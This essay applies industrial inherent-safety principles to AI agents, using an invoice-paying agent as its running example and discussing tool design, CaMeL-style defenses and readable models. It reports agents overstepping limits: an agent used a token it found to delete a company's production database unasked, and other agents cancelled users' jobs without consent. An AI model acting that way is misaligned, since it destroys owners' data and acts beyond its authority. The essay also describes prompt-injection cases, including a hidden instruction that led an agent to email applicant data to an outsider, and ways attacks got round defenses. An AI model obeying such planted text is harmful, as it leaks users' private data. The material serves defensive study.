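
Changing q from 0.01 to 0.0001 in a settings file takes seconds and raises the limit on the chance of disaster from 1% to 100%. MONA is harder to undo because its effects are in the model's parameters, but a developer can reverse them with more ordinary training. Replacing a small pump with a larger one requires buying the new pump and stopping the process to fit it. A limit built into the equipment can therefore be inherent, while a setting that people can turn back up is a safeguard. The payment cap would be closer to inherent if the company's bank could process only one payment a minute.

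Moderating an agent can also move the hazard elsewhere. If the invoices pile up, staff may start ten slow copies of the agent, which together make ten payments a minute. Safety depends on the overseer's judgement under MONA and on whoever supplies the trusted examples for a quantilizer. If 1 in 100 of the clerks' past decisions was disastrous, instead of 1 in 10,000, the quantilizer's guarantee at q = 0.01 does not rule out a disaster every time.

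## Simplify: fewer parts and error-proof interfaces

Every restriction on an agent, such as a payment cap or a speed limit, is another part that somebody has to set up correctly. Simplifying a plant means removing parts it doesn't need and designing the rest so that they are hard to assemble or operate wrongly. For AI, the principle applies most directly to what surrounds a model, including its instructions, tools, memory, filters and any other agents it works with.

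### From ten vessels to three

Hendershot describes a process for making methyl acetate, a solvent, that needed ten major pieces of equipment: a reactor, an extraction column and eight other columns. A new design combines the reaction and the separation of its products in one column and needs only two more. It also eliminates the condensers, pipes, flanges and instruments that served the old equipment. If each major item has a 2% chance of a dangerous fault in a year, and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault falls from 18% to 6%. The number of pairs of items that could interfere with each other falls from 45 to 3.

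Combining reaction and distillation in one vessel leaves fewer joints to leak and fewer valves to mix up, but it doesn't make the chemistry easier to understand. The two processes affect each other, which may well make them harder to predict than if they were separate steps. Similarly, a company can simplify the software around a model even if no one can interpret the model itself.

Hendershot also worked in a plant where the controls, like the knobs on some kitchen stoves, were in a different order from the equipment they operated. An operator who knew which vessel needed attention could still reach for the wrong control. As early as 1828, the railway engineer Robert Stephenson wanted simpler locomotive controls because the existing ones "cannot be managed by 'fools'".

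*Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* (Chemical Processing, 2015), by two ExxonMobil engineers, gives further examples. One plant supplied water, steam, air and nitrogen through hoses with similar connectors, so a worker could easily attach the wrong one. The engineers gave each supply its own type of connector. In another case, workers who were isolating a pump kept hanging their safety lock on the cabinet door, where it did not stop anyone from switching the power back on. The mistake continued despite training and two signs, and stopped only when the hasp on the door was sawn off, which left only one place for the lock.

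### Counting the parts of an agent

An invoice agent might consist of a model, instructions, six tools, a memory, and filters for incoming and outgoing text. Each part can fail alone or conflict with another, as when the memory holds a payment rule that the company has since changed. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises developers to start with the simplest design and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. It also warns that frameworks can hide a model's prompts and responses from developers, and that wrong assumptions about how the frameworks work are a common source of customer errors.

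But a system with few parts can still do a lot of damage. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends stripping down the software around a model and relying on general tools that the model already knows well. In late 2024, one of the company's models solved 49% of a set of real programming problems with only two tools, a text editor and bash. Bash is a command line that can run almost any program on a computer, so an agent can use it to delete every file it has permission to delete.

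The number of parts in a system is only a rough guide to how many ways it can go wrong, which is what matters. Under "Simplify", AIChE's checklist suggests carrying out the steps of a process in separate vessels instead of one multipurpose vessel. This requires more vessels, but each has fewer materials and pipes connected to it.

### Are more agents less safe?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told that a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Each team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight coders, who could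 not message one another.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on different work.

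The teams that missed more patients also saved more money, so part of the result reflects a different tradeoff between conflicting goals, though the tradeoff does not seem to have been deliberate. The coders kept to their own modules, and often nobody ran the finished program on real data. Coders who did notice a problem were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone. Across the models, single agents led by 24 points on the sepsis task, but by only 4 after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fits the news task less well, and all the models came from one company.

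Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when eight of them were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy, which added no agents, was to make one of the existing coders responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. The number of agents seems to matter less than whether one of them is responsible for the result.

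Agents may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. When researchers had to share an overnight computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With a smaller Claude model, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

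These figures mostly measure lost value, so they are better evidence about performance than about safety. A single coordinator also did not always do best. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. A coordinator also needs everyone's requests and access in one place, which increases the harm an outsider can do by misleading it. Using fewer agents is a sensible default, but the evidence does not support it as a rule.

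### Is another filter another complication?

Suppose a filter catches 90% of forged invoices but also stops 3% of genuine ones. If the company adds two more filters that are equally good and fail independently, then of 1,000 forgeries the first filter catches 900, the second 90 and the third 9, leaving one. Each filter also stops about nine of the day's 300 genuine invoices, so three filters send about 26 a day to a clerk. If the filters run on similar models, they will tend to miss the same forgeries, and the third may add work while catching almost no additional forgeries.

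Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured this kind of trade-off on AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office work, banking and travel booking while attackers try to misdirect them with hidden text. When one filter removed suspicious instructions from what the agent's tools returned, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks. When a second filter also removed unnecessary private details from what the agent sent to its tools, there were still no successful attacks, but the agent completed only 58% of its tasks.

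That is a good argument against the second filter on this test, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues also warn that the test's attacks are weak. A stronger attack might get past the first filter, and the second could then help catch it. Chemical engineers defend layers of protection on similar grounds. At Bhopal several safety systems had to fail together, and any one of them might have prevented the disaster or made it less severe. Anthropic gives a practical reason for at least one separate filter, which is that having a second model screen requests tends to work better than having one model both screen and answer them.

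The objection to filters is strongest when they duplicate one another. AIChE's checklist recommends eliminating redundant alarms and correcting nuisance alarms promptly, so that operators don't become complacent. A company can check whether a filter is redundant by switching it off in a trial and counting what the other filters should have caught but didn't.

### Tools that leave no room for the mistake

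Anthropic advises developers to "poka-yoke" an agent's tools, using a Japanese manufacturing term for mistake-proofing. Anthropic's own programming agent kept making errors with relative file paths, which start from the current folder, after it had moved to a different folder. Anthropic changed the tools to accept only absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, and the errors stopped. The agent could still name the wrong file, but changing folders no longer affected where a path led.

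Suppose a payment tool takes an account number and an amount. The model can then pay anyone any sum, and if it enters pence where the tool expects pounds, it pays a hundred times too much. A better tool takes only the number of an approved invoice. It looks up the supplier's account and the amount owed in the company's own records, so the model can't enter the wrong unit. It also marks the invoice as paid, so that a second request does nothing. The model can still pay an invoice that the company meant to dispute.

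Error-proofing works only if there is no easy way around it. The ExxonMobil engineers describe a plant that limited the nitrogen supply near a vessel to 75 pounds per square inch, so that operators clearing a blockage could not burst the vessel's safety disk. After trying for several hours to clear a blockage, an operator joined two hoses together and brought in nitrogen at 140 pounds per square inch from farther away. An agent that has bash as well as the error-proofed payment tool may be able to bypass the tool in a similar way, by writing its own program to contact the bank.

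### How CaMeL works

A well-designed tool limits what an agent can do with each action, but text in an email may still influence which action the agent chooses. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that prevents this influence. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

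1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The privileged model never reads the email.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can return only a value in the required format, in this case an email address.
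4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. Since the address came from an email, the label marks it as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. If the recipient is not on a trusted list, it asks the user before sending anything.

An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. But the email can still supply a false address for Bob. Willison's original design had this weakness, which CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to fix. The fixed program limits the actions an attacker can trigger, and the policy check is a safeguard on those that remain.

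In reruns described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with the policy checks turned off, and none succeeded with them on. Two other attacks got around the fixed program itself. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the system's trust in the user's first request as a related gap. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into that request, the privileged model reads it directly.

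### What the protection costs

In published results on AgentDojo, CaMeL with GPT-4o allowed no successful attacks and completed 54% of ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the same model without any defense completed 83% of the tasks, but 58% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another comparison, in which an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as the system the paper proposes.

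CaMeL reduces task success less when the model is better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL lowered success on a set of industrial tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Those two models also needed CaMeL less. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have worked.

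Defenses of this type may have a benefit that token counts and completed tasks don't measure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that they let an agent carry out more of its important actions without asking for approval. That is valuable if people tend to approve whatever an agent asks. A policy that often sends questions to the user would lose this advantage.

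### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system of several protected agents can still be vulnerable. They asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database, where they had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then pasted its summary into a message to the third, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the data to the outsider.

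Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, much as a nitrogen hose will not fit an air connector. No attacks succeeded in their tests, whereas 0.2% succeeded when each agent had only its own protection. Average success on the industrial tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

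Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the privileged model has to plan for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had this model write a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program never ran. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer them down an existing branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

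*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks the whole program before the agent runs any of it. For example, if a policy forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, the checker looks for any path through the program that would break this rule and sends it back to the privileged model to correct. The method simplifies loops and may reject some safe programs.

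All these designs have more parts than an ordinary agent. The extra parts can be worthwhile when they make a whole class of errors impossible, just as four kinds of hose connector are worth having even though one kind would be simpler to stock. But the protection depends on what the tools can do. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL on agents that could run shell commands and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. This result applies only to that adaptation, but it is unsurprising when a single permitted tool can do almost anything.

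### "Can't" and "don't"

The engineer William Levinson, in CEP (2014), recommends the Ford Motor Company's principle of "can't rather than don't". Signs telling workers not to put their hands in a punch press had failed to prevent thousands of injuries, so Ford built presses that worked only when the operator pushed two buttons, one with each hand. Levinson's test is to ask why an accident can't happen and expect a single answer. For example, nobody can connect an oxygen tank to a pipe for flammable material because the threads do not fit. He describes the protections at Bhopal as a series of "don'ts", such as don't disable the refrigeration.

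Paliskara and colleagues tried both approaches on agents placing a shared food order or booking. Written rules against checking out early or overriding other users' choices helped, but the teams still performed well below the coordinator's level. In a separate trial, the researchers reran failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the user's request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the orders without the block. A good instruction not to do something can also work very well, as the clinic results show.

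A design can meet the "can't" standard without being inherently safer. Ford's press still closes with the same force, and a mechanic could wire the two buttons together. The five questions are still necessary. Suppose the company has a payment tool that accepts any account and amount and is guarded by three filters, and replaces it with the tool that accepts only an invoice number.

The hazard is again a wrong or fraudulent payment. The new tool reduces it by removing harmful actions from the agent's reach. The agent can't pay a fraudster's account because the tool has nowhere to enter one. The old tool relied on filters to catch such a payment, and they could miss it. Just removing a surplus agent or filter would make errors less likely without changing what the remaining agent could do.

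With every filter off, the old tool could empty the £400,000 account, while the new one can pay only outstanding invoices. If there are 300 of them averaging £200, the most it could pay is about £60,000, and the money would go to real suppliers. This assumes the agent has no other way to make payments. How much CaMeL limits the worst case depends on the request. If a clerk asks for a summary of unpaid invoices, the program contains no payment step and no invoice can add one. If the clerk asks the agent to pay them, the worst case is again whatever the payment tool allows.

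A programmer could reinstate the old tool in an afternoon. The ExxonMobil engineers have the same worry about their hose connectors, because anyone with the right fittings can make an adapter, and they advise controlling the fittings carefully. The company would also have to control who can give the agent new tools.

Some of the hazard moves to the people who maintain the rules and records. CaMeL's users have to write policies and keep them up to date. This makes Willison nervous because even security specialists find it hard. The new payment tool relies completely on the supplier database, so a fraudster who persuades a clerk to change a supplier's bank details in it will receive every later payment to that supplier.

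## Simplify: architectures that people can read

An error-proofed payment tool works whether or not anyone understands the model that uses it. Some researchers want to simplify the model itself by giving it a transparent architecture, which lets people follow how it computes its output. This makes the model simple in one sense, but "simple" can also mean that it has few parts or that people can predict what it will do, and a model can have one of these properties without the others.

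### Few parts, readable parts, predictable behaviour

A program can be easy to follow even when its behaviour is hard to predict. For example, one simple program starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it takes 10 steps and never goes above 40, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232.

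By contrast, hardly any users of a pocket calculator could explain how its thousands of transistors work together, but every user knows it will show 56 for 7 × 8.

Adding parts to a neural network can even make it easier to follow. The network's neurons are small units that each combine numbers from other units and pass on a result. In an ordinary language model, one neuron may be active for many unrelated topics, so nobody can say what it is for. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and limited how many neurons in each layer could be active at once. They then had another model describe what activated a neuron and use only that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

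| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons per layer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ordinary model | 256 | None | 56.5% |
| Ordinary model that predicts text as well as the sparse one | 1,024 | None | 60.5% |
| Wide ordinary model | 8,192 | None | 66.7% |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The test covered only 100 neurons per model, so the differences among the ordinary models may be partly due to chance, but the sparse model's lead is clear. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

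Kletz wanted plants to have fewer parts because each part can break or be operated wrongly. A process engineer would hardly call a plant simpler if it had eight times as many valves, even if only a few were open at once. But Kletz's reason for counting parts applies poorly to the inside of a model, because neurons don't wear out or confuse an operator. Extra neurons mainly use more computing power.

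Of the three properties, predictability matters most for safety. People can rely on a calculator they don't understand because its makers can check its arithmetic thoroughly. Nobody can test a language model on everything people might type, so being able to read the model would be valuable if it helped people predict behavior that the tests had missed.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for readable models. She urged people making important decisions to use models they can understand from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

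Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

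The software that found these rules looked for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The software searches for the best list of its kind, though the result looks like a rule of thumb.

People usually explain an opaque model by building a second one that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched perfectly, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and its readers cannot tell which. Even when the two agree, the imitation may use different variables. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in American data, so an imitation based on race could match a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica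 made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS depended on race.

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age and number of arrests. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on the same data. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

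Rudin also points out that clerks make typing errors. If they get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), while a form with three entries has a 3% chance. This closely resembles Kletz's reasoning about valves, but it concerns the number of inputs rather than the model's readability. COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, as Rudin notes, but clerks would still have to fill in 130 entries.

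### Objections to Rudin

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it with three rules may mainly show that it is a weak baseline. Rudin partly answers this objection by citing research in which standard machine learning methods were no better than readable ones at predicting arrests.

Another objection is that opaque models find patterns that people would miss. Rudin replies that a skilled enough designer might build a readable model that finds the same patterns. This is more a hope than a demonstrated result, and Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take much more expertise and computing time to build. For an important decision, though, the extra work may well be worth doing to avoid a flawed model.

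Secrecy can also stop people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a good model should reward real improvement, so that somebody who raises their credit score has become a better borrower. That answer doesn't work for fraud. If a company publishes a rule that it checks any invoice for more than twice the supplier's usual amount, a forger will ask for 1.9 times as much as usual.

The most important limit is the kind of data, since an email or a photograph doesn't come with meaningful columns. Rudin accepted that deep learning had large advantages with images but thought designers could build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. But *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, reports that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks.

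The company with the invoice agent could follow Rudin's advice for part of its work. Its records already contain each supplier's usual amounts and the date the supplier last changed bank details, and a short list of rules may pick out suspicious invoices from that data as well as any other method. The company would still need a language model to work out what a supplier means in an angry email.

### Weight-sparse transformers

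OpenAI has tried to make language models themselves readable. Most language models are transformers, which consist largely of weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit affects many others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero.

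They trained the models on Python code in the usual way, except that after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, typically over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a search program looked for what they call a circuit, the smallest set of components that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value.

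The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. Later in the model, an attention head (a component that moves information between places in the text) finds the opening mark and copies its type to where the closing mark belongs. Disabling these nodes badly damaged the model's performance on the task. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

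Researchers also predicted a model's mistake by reading its circuit. The model had to decide whether a list in a program was flat or nested, meaning that it contained another list. Its circuit averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so b opening brackets among n tokens gave an average of roughly b/n. A flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, while a nested list with two brackets in 100 tokens gives only 0.02. This suggested that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read, made the same mistake.

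Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. AI chips are fast because they process large blocks of neighbouring numbers together, and they lose this advantage when zeros are scattered through the tables. Better software could reduce the computing power needed, but the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

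Reading the circuits also takes time. Each of the three studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work, so 1,000 equally simple behaviours would take one person about four years. The behaviours that matter most for safety are probably much more complicated. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's Alignment Forum announcement of the work, asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles a model uses in important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

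### When a readable circuit is wrong

A circuit extracted from a model is a kind of explanation, so it may have the fault that Rudin found in other explanations. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories, and the sparse models usually did have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the search program a nonsense task, producing "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

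In another test, a model had to choose a pronoun for one of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using sentences in which the two were of opposite sexes. When they were of the same sex, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits assigned almost no probability to the right answer, so they did the task differently from the model they were supposed to describe.

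Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. One precaution is to test a circuit's predictions on the full model, as OpenAI's researchers did with the long lists. Another approach is to examine weights one at a time instead of extracting circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

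### Steerling-8B and the cost of readability

Other designs give up some readability to preserve more performance. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split a transformer's information flow into two streams and restricted how its attention heads could mix information. The model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose by 8% when the heads were fully separate and by 2.5% with the limited communication between heads that Kerce and Fox recommend. Their models had 29 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

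The company Guide Labs has built a much larger one, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Software first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with some 33,000 concepts. The model learned to identify these concepts and to use them in choosing words. For each possible word, it computes

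score = labelled concepts' contributions + unlabelled concepts' contributions + remainder

Because the score is a sum, software can report exactly how much each concept contributed to a word, and an operator can increase or decrease a concept's influence.

The unlabelled concepts and the remainder are there because no list of concepts covers everything. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model restricted to a fixed list often loses accuracy, so designers add a side channel for other information. The side channel restores accuracy, but the labelled concepts no longer account for the whole answer. Steerling-8B scores 0.876 on Guide Labs' own measure, where 1 would mean that everything passes through the concepts.

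The concepts in Steerling-8B also come near the end of the computation, after a large transformer that determines which ones apply. The sum doesn't show how the transformer does this. The readable section is added to the transformer and accounts for about 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B is therefore more transparent than an ordinary model, but it isn't simpler in the sense of having fewer parts.

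Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average test score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is impressive, but these models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much readability reduces performance. A better test compared smaller models with and without the concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The company found that the models with concepts performed slightly worse, and that the gap did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B did slightly worse than expected from the smaller models, with a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.61.

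It is still much less capable than the strongest models. Guide Labs compared it with open models of about its own size, which are far less capable than the leading commercial ones. Much of this gap comes from differences in size and training, so it doesn't show how much capability is lost by making a model readable. But anyone who insists on a readable language model today has to accept a much less capable one.

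### From readable to safer

Being able to read a dangerous ability in a model doesn't make it any less dangerous, just as a glass tank holds as much chlorine as a steel one. In an example from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a prompt leads Steerling-8B to produce instructions for explosive devices. The company identifies the concepts behind the answer and suppresses them while the model is running. This is quicker than retraining, but it is a safeguard, because the model's parameters are unchanged and whoever runs the software can leave the suppression off.

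Transparency prevents harm only if somebody looks in the right place, recognizes the danger and acts on it. In Anthropic's approval experiment, the dangerous commands were in plain view, and the testers still approved about 86% of them. A person who approves a dangerous one-line command will probably not do better with a 12-node diagram.

Careful readers can also draw the wrong conclusions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption that understanding models makes them safer as largely untested, and warns that partial knowledge can create false confidence. If a team has examined 30% of a model's computations and found no sign of deception, there may still be deception in the other 70%. Even small networks are hard to explain completely. In 2023 researchers published an account of how networks learn certain algebraic operations. In 2024 another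 team argued that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete.

The best argument for transparency is that people can inspect a model before using it, when they have time, and remove what they don't like. Suppose the company's list of rules for suspicious invoices includes one that skips all checks if an email mentions the finance director's approval. A reviewer can see that a forger would exploit this rule and delete it. Since the list is the entire program, no other part of the program can bring the rule back.

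Removal is less certain in a language model. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that removes a circuit for deceptive behaviour and reports success, although a backup pathway has taken over. People can also sometimes find a flaw without a readable model. Rudin describes a medical team whose network was relying on the word "portable", which appeared on X-rays from one type of machine. She argues that a readable model would have exposed the problem, which is probably true, but the team found it in an opaque model.

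Varshney called interpretability inherently safe because it makes this removal possible. Reading the model shows people what to remove, but in Kletz's terms only the removal reduces the hazard.

The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of safety. Process engineers call a design "inherently safer" only if it has a smaller hazard. Varshney defines safety as reducing both the expected harm and the uncertainty about it. By that definition, reading a model can make it safer even if nobody changes it, because people then know more about how it might fail. This is a reasonable definition, and a company that understands its model's weaknesses can plan for them better. But Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that readable models may be less accurate on standard tests, so the company could understand its agent better and still pay more wrong invoices.

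### Five questions about a readable agent

Suppose the company replaces the opaque model in its invoice agent with an equally skilled readable one. The agent keeps the same tools and the same £400,000 account, so the hazard is still a wrong or fraudulent payment. Researchers can assess readability by circuit size or by how well descriptions predict a neuron's activity, but neither measures how much money the agent could lose.

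The replacement alone does not reduce the hazard. The hazard might decrease if a reviewer found that the model treats any message claiming to come from a director as permission to pay, and removed that behaviour completely. That would eliminate one way of losing money, but the agent could still make payments in other ways.

With every safeguard off, the agent could still empty the account. The worst case would be smaller only if the reviewer removed the agent's ability to make certain payments, which is much easier to do by changing the payment tool.

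Some designs are easier to undo than others. A weight-sparse model would need more training to become an ordinary one, so its readability is fairly permanent. An administrator can restore a suppressed concept by changing a setting, and can put a deleted rule back into a list in a minute.

The readable model may be less accurate, so the company could exchange some of the original hazard for more errors. If the model were 98% reliable per step instead of 99%, it would complete 67% of 20-step tasks on the first attempt instead of 82%. Attackers can also read a published model. OpenAI's researchers found the trick with long lists by reading a sparse model and then used it to fool ordinary models. A forger could look for weaknesses in the same way.

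## Limitation of effects, error tolerance and clear status

A model will sometimes be wrong, however well people understand it. Kletz assumed that plants and operators would sometimes fail too, so he also wanted designers to limit the effects of failures and to design equipment that tolerates errors and shows its status clearly.

### Dikes, spacing and separate credentials

A dike around a tank holds a spill without anyone having to act. But if it holds burning liquid right under the tank, the tank may burst, so AIChE's checklist suggests directing flammable spills away from the tank. Distance protects against fire and blast, which weaken as they spread. Most of the dead at Flixborough were in the control room, and another item on the checklist is whether designers can site hazardous units away from control rooms and from each other.

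The nearest software equivalent of a dike is an isolated environment, meaning a set of machines, data and logins with no connection to anything outside it. Programmers usually test changes in a staging environment, which is separate from the production environment that customers depend on. If an agent wrecks the staging environment, its owner may lose an afternoon repairing it.

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an agent working on a staging task deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had found a token, a kind of password for software, in a file on the user's machine, and used it to send a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held the live data. Nobody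 had asked the agent to delete a database. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent had judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

The most important missing separation was between the credentials for staging and production. The two environments were separate, but the agent could reach a token that gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or even one environment, and with a token for staging only, the agent could not have deleted the production volume. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder of PocketOS says that the company had created the token for routine work on internet domains and did not know it could delete volumes. Railway concedes that its software did not make the right choice of token obvious.

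The backups were not separate enough either. The founder complains that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway says the command also deleted the database entries for the backups, which made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered all the data, and keeps another set of backups at a different site in case of disasters.

Other owners have been less fortunate. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. (The title means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame", which is how the agent reported its mistake.)

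A company can also limit the damage from a failure by releasing a new version to a few copies of an agent first. If each copy can pay out £5,000 a day, a faulty update to four copies puts £20,000 a day at risk, compared with £1 million for all 200. This staged release works for faults that appear within the first few days, but it doesn't help with a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year, or with an attacker who waits until every copy has the update.

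Physical distance does little to limit damage in software. Heat and blast weaken as they travel, but a command to delete a database is just as destructive when it comes from another continent. Two systems are separate if no login works on both, or if they have no weakness in common.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two tanks a mile apart can still fail together if their valves come from the same bad batch. Similarly, if a company relies on one model everywhere, a flaw in that model can cause failures across the company. A model from another developer can check the first one's work or take over when it fails, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

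*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For the 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

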